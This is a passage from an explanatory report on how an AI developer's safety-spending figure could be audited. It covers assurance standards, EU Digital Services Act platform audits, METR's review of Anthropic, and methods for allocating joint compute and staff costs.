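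Even in a limited assurance engagement, a practitioner who comes across evidence of a possible material misstatement must keep investigating until it is clear whether the statement is wrong. But a practitioner who asks a few questions and looks at trends may never come across such evidence.

The practitioner can give separate conclusions on different parts of a developer's statement, at different levels of assurance. The developer could buy reasonable assurance for pay and outside fees, which have good records, and limited assurance for compute until its logging improved. This would be cheaper than reasonable assurance on everything, and it would show readers which part of the total was weaker.

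### Agreed-upon procedures and the US standards

A developer that has no suitable criteria yet could hire an accountant to carry out agreed-upon procedures. The developer and the accountant, perhaps with a lender or a large investor, agree on a list of specific tests. The accountant performs them and reports the results, but gives no opinion on whether the safety figure is right. This work is therefore not assurance under ISAE 3000, and the IAASB has a separate standard for it, ISRS 4400.

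For instance, the accountant might draw 50 jobs labelled as safety research from one month's logs and look up the stated purpose of each. The report could list 46 jobs whose purpose matched the label, three with no stated purpose and one that tested a model's coding ability. Readers would decide for themselves whether four doubtful jobs out of 50 mattered.

This suits a new subject, because work can begin before people agree on a complete definition of safety. But a developer could easily abuse it by choosing tests it knew it would pass, such as checking that the total had been added up correctly, and then announcing that an accounting firm had examined its safety spending. Readers therefore need to see the list of tests and notice what is missing from it.

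In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own standards for the same three services. An examination (AT-C 205) provides reasonable assurance, a review (AT-C 210) provides limited assurance, and AT-C 215 covers agreed-upon procedures. A US developer that announced a "review" of its safety figure would be using the technical term for the weaker level of assurance, though most readers would not know it.

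### ISSA 5000 and the choice of standard

ISSA 5000, a newer standard on sustainability information, might apply instead of ISAE 3000. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), the board issued it in November 2024. It takes effect for information on periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies the first full year it covers is 2027. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that the standard applies to all assurance on sustainability information, whether the reporting is compulsory or voluntary and however the company presents it. ISAE 3000 remains in use for other subjects. Each country decides whether to adopt ISSA 5000, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Jurisdictional Adoption Details* tracks which have done so.

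Safety spending reported in a company's sustainability statement is clearly sustainability information, but a figure on a developer's website is harder to classify. The EU's reporting standards treat harm to consumers as a sustainability topic, so a practitioner could reasonably apply ISSA 5000 to the cost of preventing that harm. The case for applying it to Anthropic's 6% estimate is weaker, because Anthropic published the estimate to show the pace of AI development.

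A dollar amount raises another problem because ISAE 3000 excludes historical financial information, meaning information in financial terms about past events that comes mainly from a company's accounting system. The invented developer could take its researchers' pay straight from the accounts. But $450 million of its $750 million total is compute for experiments and misuse filters, and the developer needs usage logs as well as bills to calculate that amount. A practitioner could therefore argue either way about whether the total comes mainly from the accounting system.

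| Where the safety figure appears | Standard that would probably apply |
|---|---|
| In a note to the accounts | Auditing standards, as part of the yearly audit |
| In a separate schedule of dollar amounts drawn mainly from the accounts | Standards for auditing or reviewing historical financial information |
| On a website, as a share of chip-hours or staff time | ISAE 3000, or ISSA 5000 if the practitioner treats AI safety as a sustainability topic |
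| In a sustainability statement | ISSA 5000, or the EU's own standard once there is one |

All of these standards require the practitioner to have suitable rules to test the figure against, so the choice of standard affects the procedures and the wording of the report more than this basic problem.

### Who audits the platforms, and on what

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online services handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and complaints. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes these services pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses compliance with all of Chapter III (Articles 11 to 48) and with any of the platform's commitments under voluntary codes of conduct. The number of obligations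 varies because some articles impose no duty on platforms and others apply only to certain services, such as marketplaces.

The European Commission set detailed rules for the audits in a separate regulation, which gives auditors a special role in assessing compliance early on. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

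Nineteen services published their first reports at the end of 2024. EY audited those of Google and Meta, while FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI, a company that tests AI systems, audited Wikipedia. KPMG compared the reports and found that 17 of the 19 relied on ISAE 3000. The exceptions were Wikipedia and X, and KPMG could not tell which standard their auditors had used to claim reasonable assurance. KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in promoting the profession's own standard, but readers do need to know which standard an auditor followed to judge what "reasonable assurance" means. X changed auditors for the second round, and BDO (2025) conducted that audit under ISAE 3000.

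### What the platform auditors concluded

The auditors found fault with most services in both years. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified reports in the first year, with Wikipedia the only exception. In the second year, 19 of the 23 audited services received negative opinions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) also covers 23 services, comprising 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG found that the duties on content moderation attracted the most negative opinions that year.

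These results are some evidence that an audit firm can criticise the company that pays it. They are weaker evidence of how badly the platforms behaved, because a service that failed one duty out of dozens gets the same overall opinion as one that failed most of them. A safety-spending statement would need a more informative conclusion, so that if the auditor of the invented developer objected to $5 million out of $750 million, readers would know that the rest was sound.

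The Commission had opened formal investigations into seven of the services in the first round. KPMG reports that auditors declined to give an overall opinion on two services and declined to judge some individual obligations at every service under investigation. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon reach a different answer from the same facts. But it left readers without a conclusion on some of the duties that most concerned the regulator.

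### Vague duties and missing criteria

Some of the DSA's duties are easy to test. For example, Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling the user, which an auditor can check by opening the app. Articles 34 and 35 are much harder to test. They require a service to assess the systemic risks it creates, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, and to reduce them by measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, but the law does not specify how much reduction is enough. KPMG found that platforms interpreted these two articles differently in the first round.

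DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists five structural weaknesses in the audit reports. It criticizes gaps in the auditors' coverage and their apparent reluctance to interpret the law or examine systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommendation systems. According to the paper, platforms also defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. An auditor using such a benchmark may confirm that a platform did everything it planned without learning whether the plan was good.

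The auditors have a reasonable defence. Interpreting a new law is up to the Commission and the courts, and an accounting firm that invented its own test of "effective" would be making policy. Two firms might also invent different tests, so nobody could compare their clients. The DSA Observatory itself considers the platforms' benchmarks a useful disclosure, because outsiders can now read them and argue about them.

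That defence of the auditors is convincing, but it also supports the main point, that more testing cannot make up for a lack of adequate criteria. A developer's claim that it spends "enough" on safety lacks such criteria, as does a duty to reduce risk effectively. A claim that it spent $500 million under a published definition is closer to Article 38 because an auditor has criteria to test it against, although the check would take far longer.

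Even well-defined numbers can be difficult to verify. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied how the auditors of the first 19 services checked the platforms' transparency practices and found significant problems that recurred across platforms. People had called for outside verification because they had long questioned whether the platforms' own data were accurate and complete.

Article 42 of the DSA requires something close to a disclosure of safety spending. The largest platforms must publish how many people they assign to content moderation in the EU, broken down by language, and an auditor must check the disclosure. Some technology companies therefore already have to report the resources they devote to preventing harm. Staff numbers are easier to verify than spending, but the problem of joint costs remains, because someone has to decide how to count an employee who moderates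 posts in the morning and trains an advertising filter in the afternoon.

Choosing what to examine is also difficult. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses the strengths and weaknesses of sampling and of legal analysis of individual pieces of content. An auditor who looked only at posts that users had reported would miss illegal posts that nobody reported. Similarly, an auditor of AI safety research who sampled only the jobs labelled as safety would find capability work wrongly counted as safety, but not safety work that the developer had missed. To find both, the auditor would have to sample from all the jobs.

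### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 relied on expert judgement and unusual access, not on an assurance standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

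METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous about the main estimate.

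An accountant would have struggled to give assurance on that conclusion, because there is no accepted rule for measuring how fast a company's models improve. Different reasonable assumptions about the benchmark data give 1.1 or 2.9 times the earlier rate. ISAE 3000 allows a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring as well as the checking, but the practitioner still needs suitable criteria. METR could answer an important question before anyone had written such criteria.

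However, METR could not show readers much of its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, so outside researchers might well have interpreted it differently. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

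Audits, like this review, keep evidence confidential. Auditors do not publish payroll records or contracts, and readers of a clean audit report see almost none of the evidence behind it. They can rely on the report because the auditor applied published rules to a published statement, kept records that another experienced practitioner could follow, and may face discipline or a lawsuit for poor work. METR has no comparable system behind it, so readers depend more on its published reasoning, which the redactions made less persuasive.

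A less noticed change was more damaging for a safety-spending figure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It would have been the first outside test of the kind of figure behind Anthropic's 6% estimate, which Anthropic had said independent evaluators would monitor. The company may have worried about competitors, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

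Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner could not agree to such a change without a reasonable justification, and could not ignore evidence already collected. If the compute split were the whole subject of the engagement and the developer withdrew access, the practitioner would disclaim a conclusion or resign. The rule would not force a developer to continue, but the practitioner would have to respond to the withdrawal.

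### METR's independence

Before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at will, and that some of METR's people had close social ties to AI companies' employees. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

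METR is stricter than an audit firm about funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, whereas an auditor is paid by the companies it audits. METR does accept large amounts of free model use. During the assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

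METR's results also suggest that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also published its complaint about the redactions. Even so, METR acknowledges that such criticism could affect its future access. Gyges's argument is strongest here, because a company that loses its auditor has to tell investors and find another, while Anthropic has no legal duty to replace METR.

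The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller review in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic also gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The November assessment, which began two months before Anthropic announced these terms, had allowed the company to redact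 any non-public information.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It believes evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in a developer or depend on it financially. An accounting firm would bring experience with payroll, invoices and sampling, while METR's staff are better qualified to decide whether an experiment was safety research. A check of safety spending would need both kinds of expertise, and ISAE 3000 already has rules for an accountant who uses an outside expert.

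### Graded audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes turning this kind of review into a regular system. The proposal comes from a group including the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors able to be more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. The lower two are the most relevant to what developers allow now.

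| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | Months at least |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's practices more broadly |
| Access to models | Several versions, through the interface that customers' software uses | Partial access to the inner workings, and the ability to remove safeguards |
| Company information | A limited amount about that system and related decisions | Safety documents, governance records, past incidents, staff interviews and compute allocation records |

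"Limited assurance" means something different here than in ISAE 3000, where an accountant chooses the level of assurance according to how much risk of error is acceptable and what form the conclusion will take. The AALs depend more on how long auditors spend and what they can see. A developer could give an auditor enough access for AAL-2 and still receive no formal conclusion on any particular statement.

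METR's assessment resembles AAL-2 in some ways, since it lasted eleven weeks and included interviews and internal records. But METR neither requested nor received hands-on access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and it did not finish checking how compute was allocated. At AAL-2 the auditor would have the compute records from the start, which would make it harder for a company to remove that part of the work halfway through.

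The records would show how many chip-hours each job used, but the auditor would still need a written rule for counting jobs that serve both safety and another purpose. An auditor who wrote that rule during the engagement would produce a new estimate, which the developer could dispute as easily as outsiders can dispute Anthropic's estimate.

Records can also be falsified. Dean and Larsen argue that basic compute logs would not be reliable enough to verify an industry-wide slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even then. In their example, capabilities research takes about two-thirds of a developer's compute and other research only 4%. If the 6% is a share of all compute, an error of that size would barely affect the conclusion about capabilities research but could exceed all the compute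 used for safety research.

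## What an audited safety-spending line would require

A developer that wanted an audited safety figure would have to write its own rules before an auditor could start. It would have to decide which work counts, which companies and months the figure covers, how to record staff time and computing, and how to treat costs that serve both safety and another purpose. It would also need a way to stop its managers from changing the rules in a year when the figure disappointed them.

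### Drawing the boundary

Westover and Sheffield offer the closest thing to a ready-made boundary, though their aim is to define "capabilities activities" rather than safety work. They would limit the compute used for these activities, and they want the definition to meet three conditions. First, the limit should substantially slow AI progress. Second, it should still do so if companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves AI.

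Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work is a crude definition that meets all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield start from this definition but allow exclusions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The exclusions let a company under a limit keep using compute for safety, and they keep models available to outsiders, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The two researchers accept that dropping either exclusion would make the definition easier to apply.

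An accountant could use this structure. Its main advantage is that a job counts as capabilities work unless the developer can show that it belongs in an exclusion, much as a business must justify an expense before deducting it from taxable profit. An auditor who finds a job with no stated purpose can therefore classify it as capabilities work without guessing.

The definition treats work that needs little compute as negligible, which is sensible if the aim is to slow AI down but does not work for measuring cost. The invented developer from earlier sections spends $240 million of its $750 million safety total, nearly a third, on pay. The developer also cannot find its safety costs by subtracting capabilities work from its total spending, because the remainder includes serving customers and developing products. It therefore needs a definition that states what counts as safety work.

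Gan points out that genuine safety work can also advance capabilities, and it isn't always possible to predict when. A study of how a model makes plans might lead to a better training method a year later. The boundary of safety spending should therefore depend on what the developer recorded before the work began, not on how the work turned out.

The hypothetical developer might define a cost as wholly a safety cost if the developer recorded in advance that the work was meant to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm, and the work had no other main purpose. If the work also had another main purpose, such as making the model more useful, the cost is joint. All other costs are excluded from the safety-spending line. Under this definition, a misuse filter is wholly a safety cost, and protection against model theft is a joint cost.

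The developer could test the definition before relying on it. Two people who had not worked on the projects could separately classify the same 100 computing jobs, picked at random with larger jobs more likely to be chosen. If they disagreed about eight jobs, the classification of roughly 8% of the compute would depend on who did it, and the developer should rewrite the definition.

### Choosing the companies and the period

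The simplest choice is for the safety-spending line to cover the same group of companies and the same financial year as the audited accounts, so that an auditor can trace the safety costs to totals already tested. A developer that reported only on its research subsidiary could leave out the cost of filters that another subsidiary runs, or make safety spending look like a larger share by dividing it by a smaller total.

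Comparing safety spending with total expenses works badly for a conglomerate. Alphabet's expenses include payments to distribute its search engine, and SpaceX's include rockets, so safety would be a tiny share of either total even if the company spent heavily on it. Such a company should also report safety spending as a share of what it spends on developing and running AI.

The rule must also cover spending that the company records as an asset. If the line is a share of the year's expenses, it should include only costs charged that year, and newly capitalised spending should appear beside it. Otherwise a developer could count the full cost of a capitalised misuse filter as safety spending and compare it with expenses that include only one year's amortisation of the filter.

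### Recording staff time

Payroll records show what each person cost but not what they worked on. For the developer's 300 full-time safety researchers, contracts and project lists are probably enough to establish that. The $40 million of staff pay in its testing costs is harder to verify. Suppose it comes from 400 engineers who cost $200 million a year and spend an average of a fifth of their time trying to make unreleased models misbehave. If the developer asked them in December how much of their time this took, and they remembered it as a quarter, it would report $50 million for the same work.

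Weekly time records would be much better than memory, and they need not be detailed. An engineer could assign each half-day to one of a short list of projects, and the auditor could check a sample against calendars, code changes and the computing jobs the engineer started. The developer would then multiply the full cost of employing each person, including share awards, by the fraction of their time spent on safety.

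People will resent this, and some will fill in the same numbers every week. An auditor should be suspicious of an engineer who reports exactly 20% every week of a year in which the developer released three models.

### Measuring and pricing compute

Logs of computing jobs can be more detailed than timesheets. For each research job, Dean and Larsen would have the company record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. An auditor could then trace the job to a project even if no person had launched it.

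The developer still has to convert chip-hours into dollars. Suppose its safety experiments used 35 million hours on its own chips, at $2 of depreciation an hour, and 60 million hours on rented chips, at $3 an hour, for a total of $250 million. Capacity rented at short notice can cost far more than capacity under a long contract. If the developer attributed all 60 million rented hours to short-notice chips at $6 an hour, the same experiments would appear to cost $430 million. To prevent this, it should charge every job the year's average cost for that type of chip, whichever contract the chip came from.

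A company also needs a rule for the cost of idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. If the invented developer's $250 million covered only working hours, spreading the cost of the same proportion of idle time over all its jobs would raise the amount to about $269 million. A company can reasonably include or exclude idle time, provided it does so consistently.

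Dean and Larsen describe a thorough compute audit with an error of about 6%, but even that would not cover staff time, prices or the division of joint costs.

### Dividing a joint cost

Earlier sections assumed the invented developer had already divided its joint costs. Suppose instead that its $750 million covers only work done entirely for safety, and that its research expense also includes a $500 million training run that makes its next model both safer and more useful. Total expenses are still $10 billion. The developer estimates the run would have cost $400 million without the safety goals, so safety added $100 million.

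| Rule for the training run | Amount counted | Safety-spending line | Share of total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | $0 | $750m | 7.5% |
| Count only what safety added | $100m | $850m | 8.5% |
| Split it equally | $250m | $1,000m | 10% |
| Count all of it | $500m | $1,250m | 12.5% |

Each of these figures could pass an audit against its own rule. Under the first rule, the auditor would check that the $750 million included no joint costs. Under the second, the auditor would also have to test the $400 million estimate, perhaps by comparing the run with its original budget or with an earlier run that had no safety goals. For an equal split, the auditor would need little beyond the total cost and proof that the run had both purposes.

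Counting all of it is the most doubtful option, because a practitioner might decide that the rule is not neutral if it favours a high figure. The developer could answer that objection by labelling the figure accurately, for example as "total cost of work done wholly or partly for safety". The $1,250 million would then be correct, though a newspaper might still report that the company spent an eighth of its budget on safety.

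Cost accountants test divisions like these with the rule that no purpose should bear more than it would have cost to pursue alone. Suppose a separate run with only the safety goals would have cost $200 million. An equal split fails the test because it charges safety $250 million. By this test, a fair share for safety is between the $100 million it added to the shared run and $200 million. When a cost has two purposes, the Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages these two amounts. That gives $150 million, which makes the line $900 million, or 9%.

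This is better reasoned than an equal split, but it depends on the developer's own two estimates of training runs that never took place. Publishing the parts separately would be more useful: $750 million spent wholly on safety, and a $500 million joint run to which safety added an estimated $100 million. Readers could then calculate any of the four figures in the table and see how much the rule changes the result.

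### BT's regulatory accounts

The British telecoms company BT has for years had to publicly allocate shared costs among its services. It owns much of the network that its competitors rent. In markets where the regulator, Ofcom, has found that BT has significant market power, BT must publish separate yearly accounts showing what the regulated services cost. Ofcom can use these costs when it limits BT's prices, so assigning head-office costs to a regulated service may raise what competitors pay.

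Ofcom's *Review of BT's cost attribution methodologies* (2015) distinguishes allocation, which assigns a whole cost to one category, from apportionment, which divides a cost among several categories because the company cannot identify it with only one. An AI company would have to apportion the cost of the joint training run.

BT apportioned its general overheads according to pay and the return on assets, and Ofcom thought this did not properly reflect the activities that caused the overheads. Ofcom estimated how much of the cost reported for 2013/14 would move away from regulated markets if BT corrected its errors and adopted Ofcom's proposed methods.

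| Regulated markets | Correcting errors | Changing methods | Total moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed access (lines to homes and businesses) | £5m | £155m | £160m |
| Business connectivity | £19m | £55m | £74m |
| Narrowband | £7m | £6m | £13m |
| Wholesale broadband | £5m | £10m | £15m |
| Total | £36m | £226m | £262m |

Mistakes in spreadsheets and misassigned costs account for only 14% of the £262 million. The rest comes from disagreement over the right method, and an auditor who tested whether BT had followed its own method would have had no reason to object. The consultants Ofcom hired, Cartesian, were satisfied that BT's system was "free from bias" and thought most of their many concerns made no material difference. Yet the proposed changes would have taken costs out of all four groups of regulated markets, so a company's methods can end up favouring it even when it doesn't cheat.

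These amounts were estimates attached to proposals, and they changed during the review. Ofcom's *Review of BT’s cost attribution methodologies. Second consultation* (2015) ran from 13 November to 14 December. Ofcom then used data BT supplied in February 2016 to calculate adjustments that also covered property and electricity, underground ducts, software and fibre.

Ofcom judged BT's methods against seven ranked principles. The first three are completeness, accuracy and objectivity, and the fifth is causality, which means that costs should be assigned to the activities that cause them. Causality is a reason to count only the $100 million that safety added to the training run, since the developer would have paid the other $400 million anyway.

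Ofcom can direct BT to change its method, but no authority can make an AI developer change how it calculates its safety figure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants third-party auditors to verify regular reports on how developers use their compute, ideally with government support. Without that support, a developer could keep using a method that everyone else thought was wrong.

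### Controlling changes to the method

Ofcom (2014) had already decided to take a greater role in how BT prepares these accounts. BT remains responsible for them and may change its methods for good reasons. Four months before the accounts, it must publish a report explaining each proposed change and its likely effect, and Ofcom can block changes that conflict with its principles. BT must also publish an audited reconciliation with the accounts, showing what the figures would have been under the old methods. Ofcom can also require BT to publish Ofcom's comments alongside the audited accounts, as BT (2018) did for 2017/18.

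A developer could copy most of this without a regulator. It could publish its definition of safety spending before the year begins and announce any changes to it months before the results. Someone in finance could approve every move of a job or a person between categories, with a record of who requested it and why. The approver's bonus should not depend on the safety figure.

Outsiders could check some of the sorting themselves. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report on compute describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classified this way really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If the proportion were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Readers would also have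 to recognise the misclassification from the company's own description of the project.

The yearly figures should then appear on the same basis, with the earlier version still visible. The invented developer's table might look like this.

| $ million | 2027 | 2026, restated | 2026, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly safety costs | 750 | 640 | 600 |
| Joint training runs, full cost | 500 | 300 | 340 |
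| Of which added by safety | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Total expenses | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Wholly safety costs as a share | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |

Between the two reports, the developer reclassified $40 million of training from joint to purely safety work. Without the middle column, the developer's safety share would appear to have held steady.

### A note or a separate schedule

The yearly audit would cover a note to the accounts, but the auditor plans the work around the accounts as a whole. The invented developer makes a profit of $2 billion before interest and tax. An auditor who started from the customary 5% of profit might tolerate errors of up to about $100 million. An error of $90 million would be within that limit, but it is 12% of the costs that are wholly for safety.

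A separate schedule lets the practitioner base the threshold on the safety figure itself. At 5% of $750 million, the threshold would be $37.5 million. The schedule could also include the definition, the joint costs and any changes in method, which would be a lot to put in a note. The developer should publish the schedule with the annual report and reconcile it to the lines of the income statement, so that investors know which costs the auditor has already tested. The developer should also pay for reasonable assurance.

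The wording of the opinion also matters, because a practitioner can conclude either that a figure follows the stated rules or that it gives a fair picture under those rules. The practitioner could reach the first conclusion for any of the four treatments of the training run. The second would also require the practitioner to consider whether the presentation misleads, and the practitioner might insist that a developer reporting $1,250 million show the full cost of the joint run separately.

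### Relabelling

People who work on these figures rightly worry about relabelling. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown in which a developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%. A developer could get credit without slowing down by relabelling 4 points of capabilities research as other research. Its reported other research would double to 8%, while its reported capabilities research would fall only from 64% to 60%, which few readers would find suspicious.

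Dean and Larsen warn that once a company has a target to meet, misclassification can happen without explicit deception. If safety projects get chips more quickly, researchers will find a safety purpose for what they already wanted to do. Some developers may also move work to computers that their own logs don't cover. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state in the report that they are not doing either, so that a false statement would be easier to punish.

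Fixed definitions would stop a developer from improving its figure by redefining safety each year, and a published method would let outsiders notice such changes. A common industry standard would go further by preventing developers from choosing the most flattering definition. None of these measures would show a researcher's real reason for running an experiment. The auditor needs an expert for that, one who can read the code and is willing to say when the stated purpose makes no sense.

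### Spending and results

A developer could spend $750 million on safety research and learn nothing, while a rival makes its models safer for half as much. Spending can also fall without testing getting worse. If the invented developer automated its testing and cut the cost from $100 million to $60 million without missing any more faults, its safety-spending line would fall by $40 million. A developer that had promised to keep spending 7.5% might then waste the savings to keep its promise.

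Gan's economic model illustrates how loosely safety spending is connected to results. A developer in the model moves compute from customers to safety research, doing more of it early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on how risky full-speed development is assumed to be. The reductions are 24 and 11 percentage points, although the limit on lost customer services is the same in both cases. Because the model favours early safety work, two developers that spend the same amount over five years could also face quite different risks. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not measurements of real research.

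Better accounting cannot answer this objection, because no published method, fixed definition or industry standard can make spending a measure of results. Other costs in the accounts have the same limit. A drug company's research expense does not show whether its drugs work, but investors still want to know when the company halves it. A safety-spending line could likewise show that a developer had cut its spending while saying it was redoubling its safety efforts. To learn whether those efforts worked, readers would also need test results and incident records.

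### Confidentiality and the cost of an audit

Competitors would learn little from the proposed schedule because its figures are annual totals. BT's reports are arguably more sensitive, since they give costs for markets in which its competitors are also its customers. Publishing descriptions of the 30 sampled projects would be riskier, because even a short summary might reveal a promising line of research. A developer could instead show the full descriptions to the auditor and publish only the number of mislabeled projects, but outsiders could then no longer judge the labels for themselves.

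A common standard would help most with the complaint that one company has to disclose while its competitors don't. If every large developer published the same schedule, each would learn roughly as much about its competitors as it revealed about itself.

No developer appears to have published what an audit like this would cost, so any figure is a guess. If the work took 20,000 hours at an average of $400 an hour, including outside AI experts, the fee would be $8 million, about 1% of the invented developer's safety costs and less than 0.1% of its total expenses. Keeping time records would add about $1.4 million if 700 people spent ten minutes a week on them for 48 weeks, a total of 5,600 hours at their average pay. The first year would cost more because the developer would have to build the logs, but a company that cannot trace billions of dollars of computing to its projects has good reasons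 to build them anyway.

A small developer would find an audit harder to afford. A $1 million audit fee would be 5% of a $20 million safety budget, and the company might reasonably prefer to spend the money on two more researchers. A common standard would lower the fee because auditors could reuse their tests across clients. It could also let small developers begin with limited assurance or exempt them altogether.
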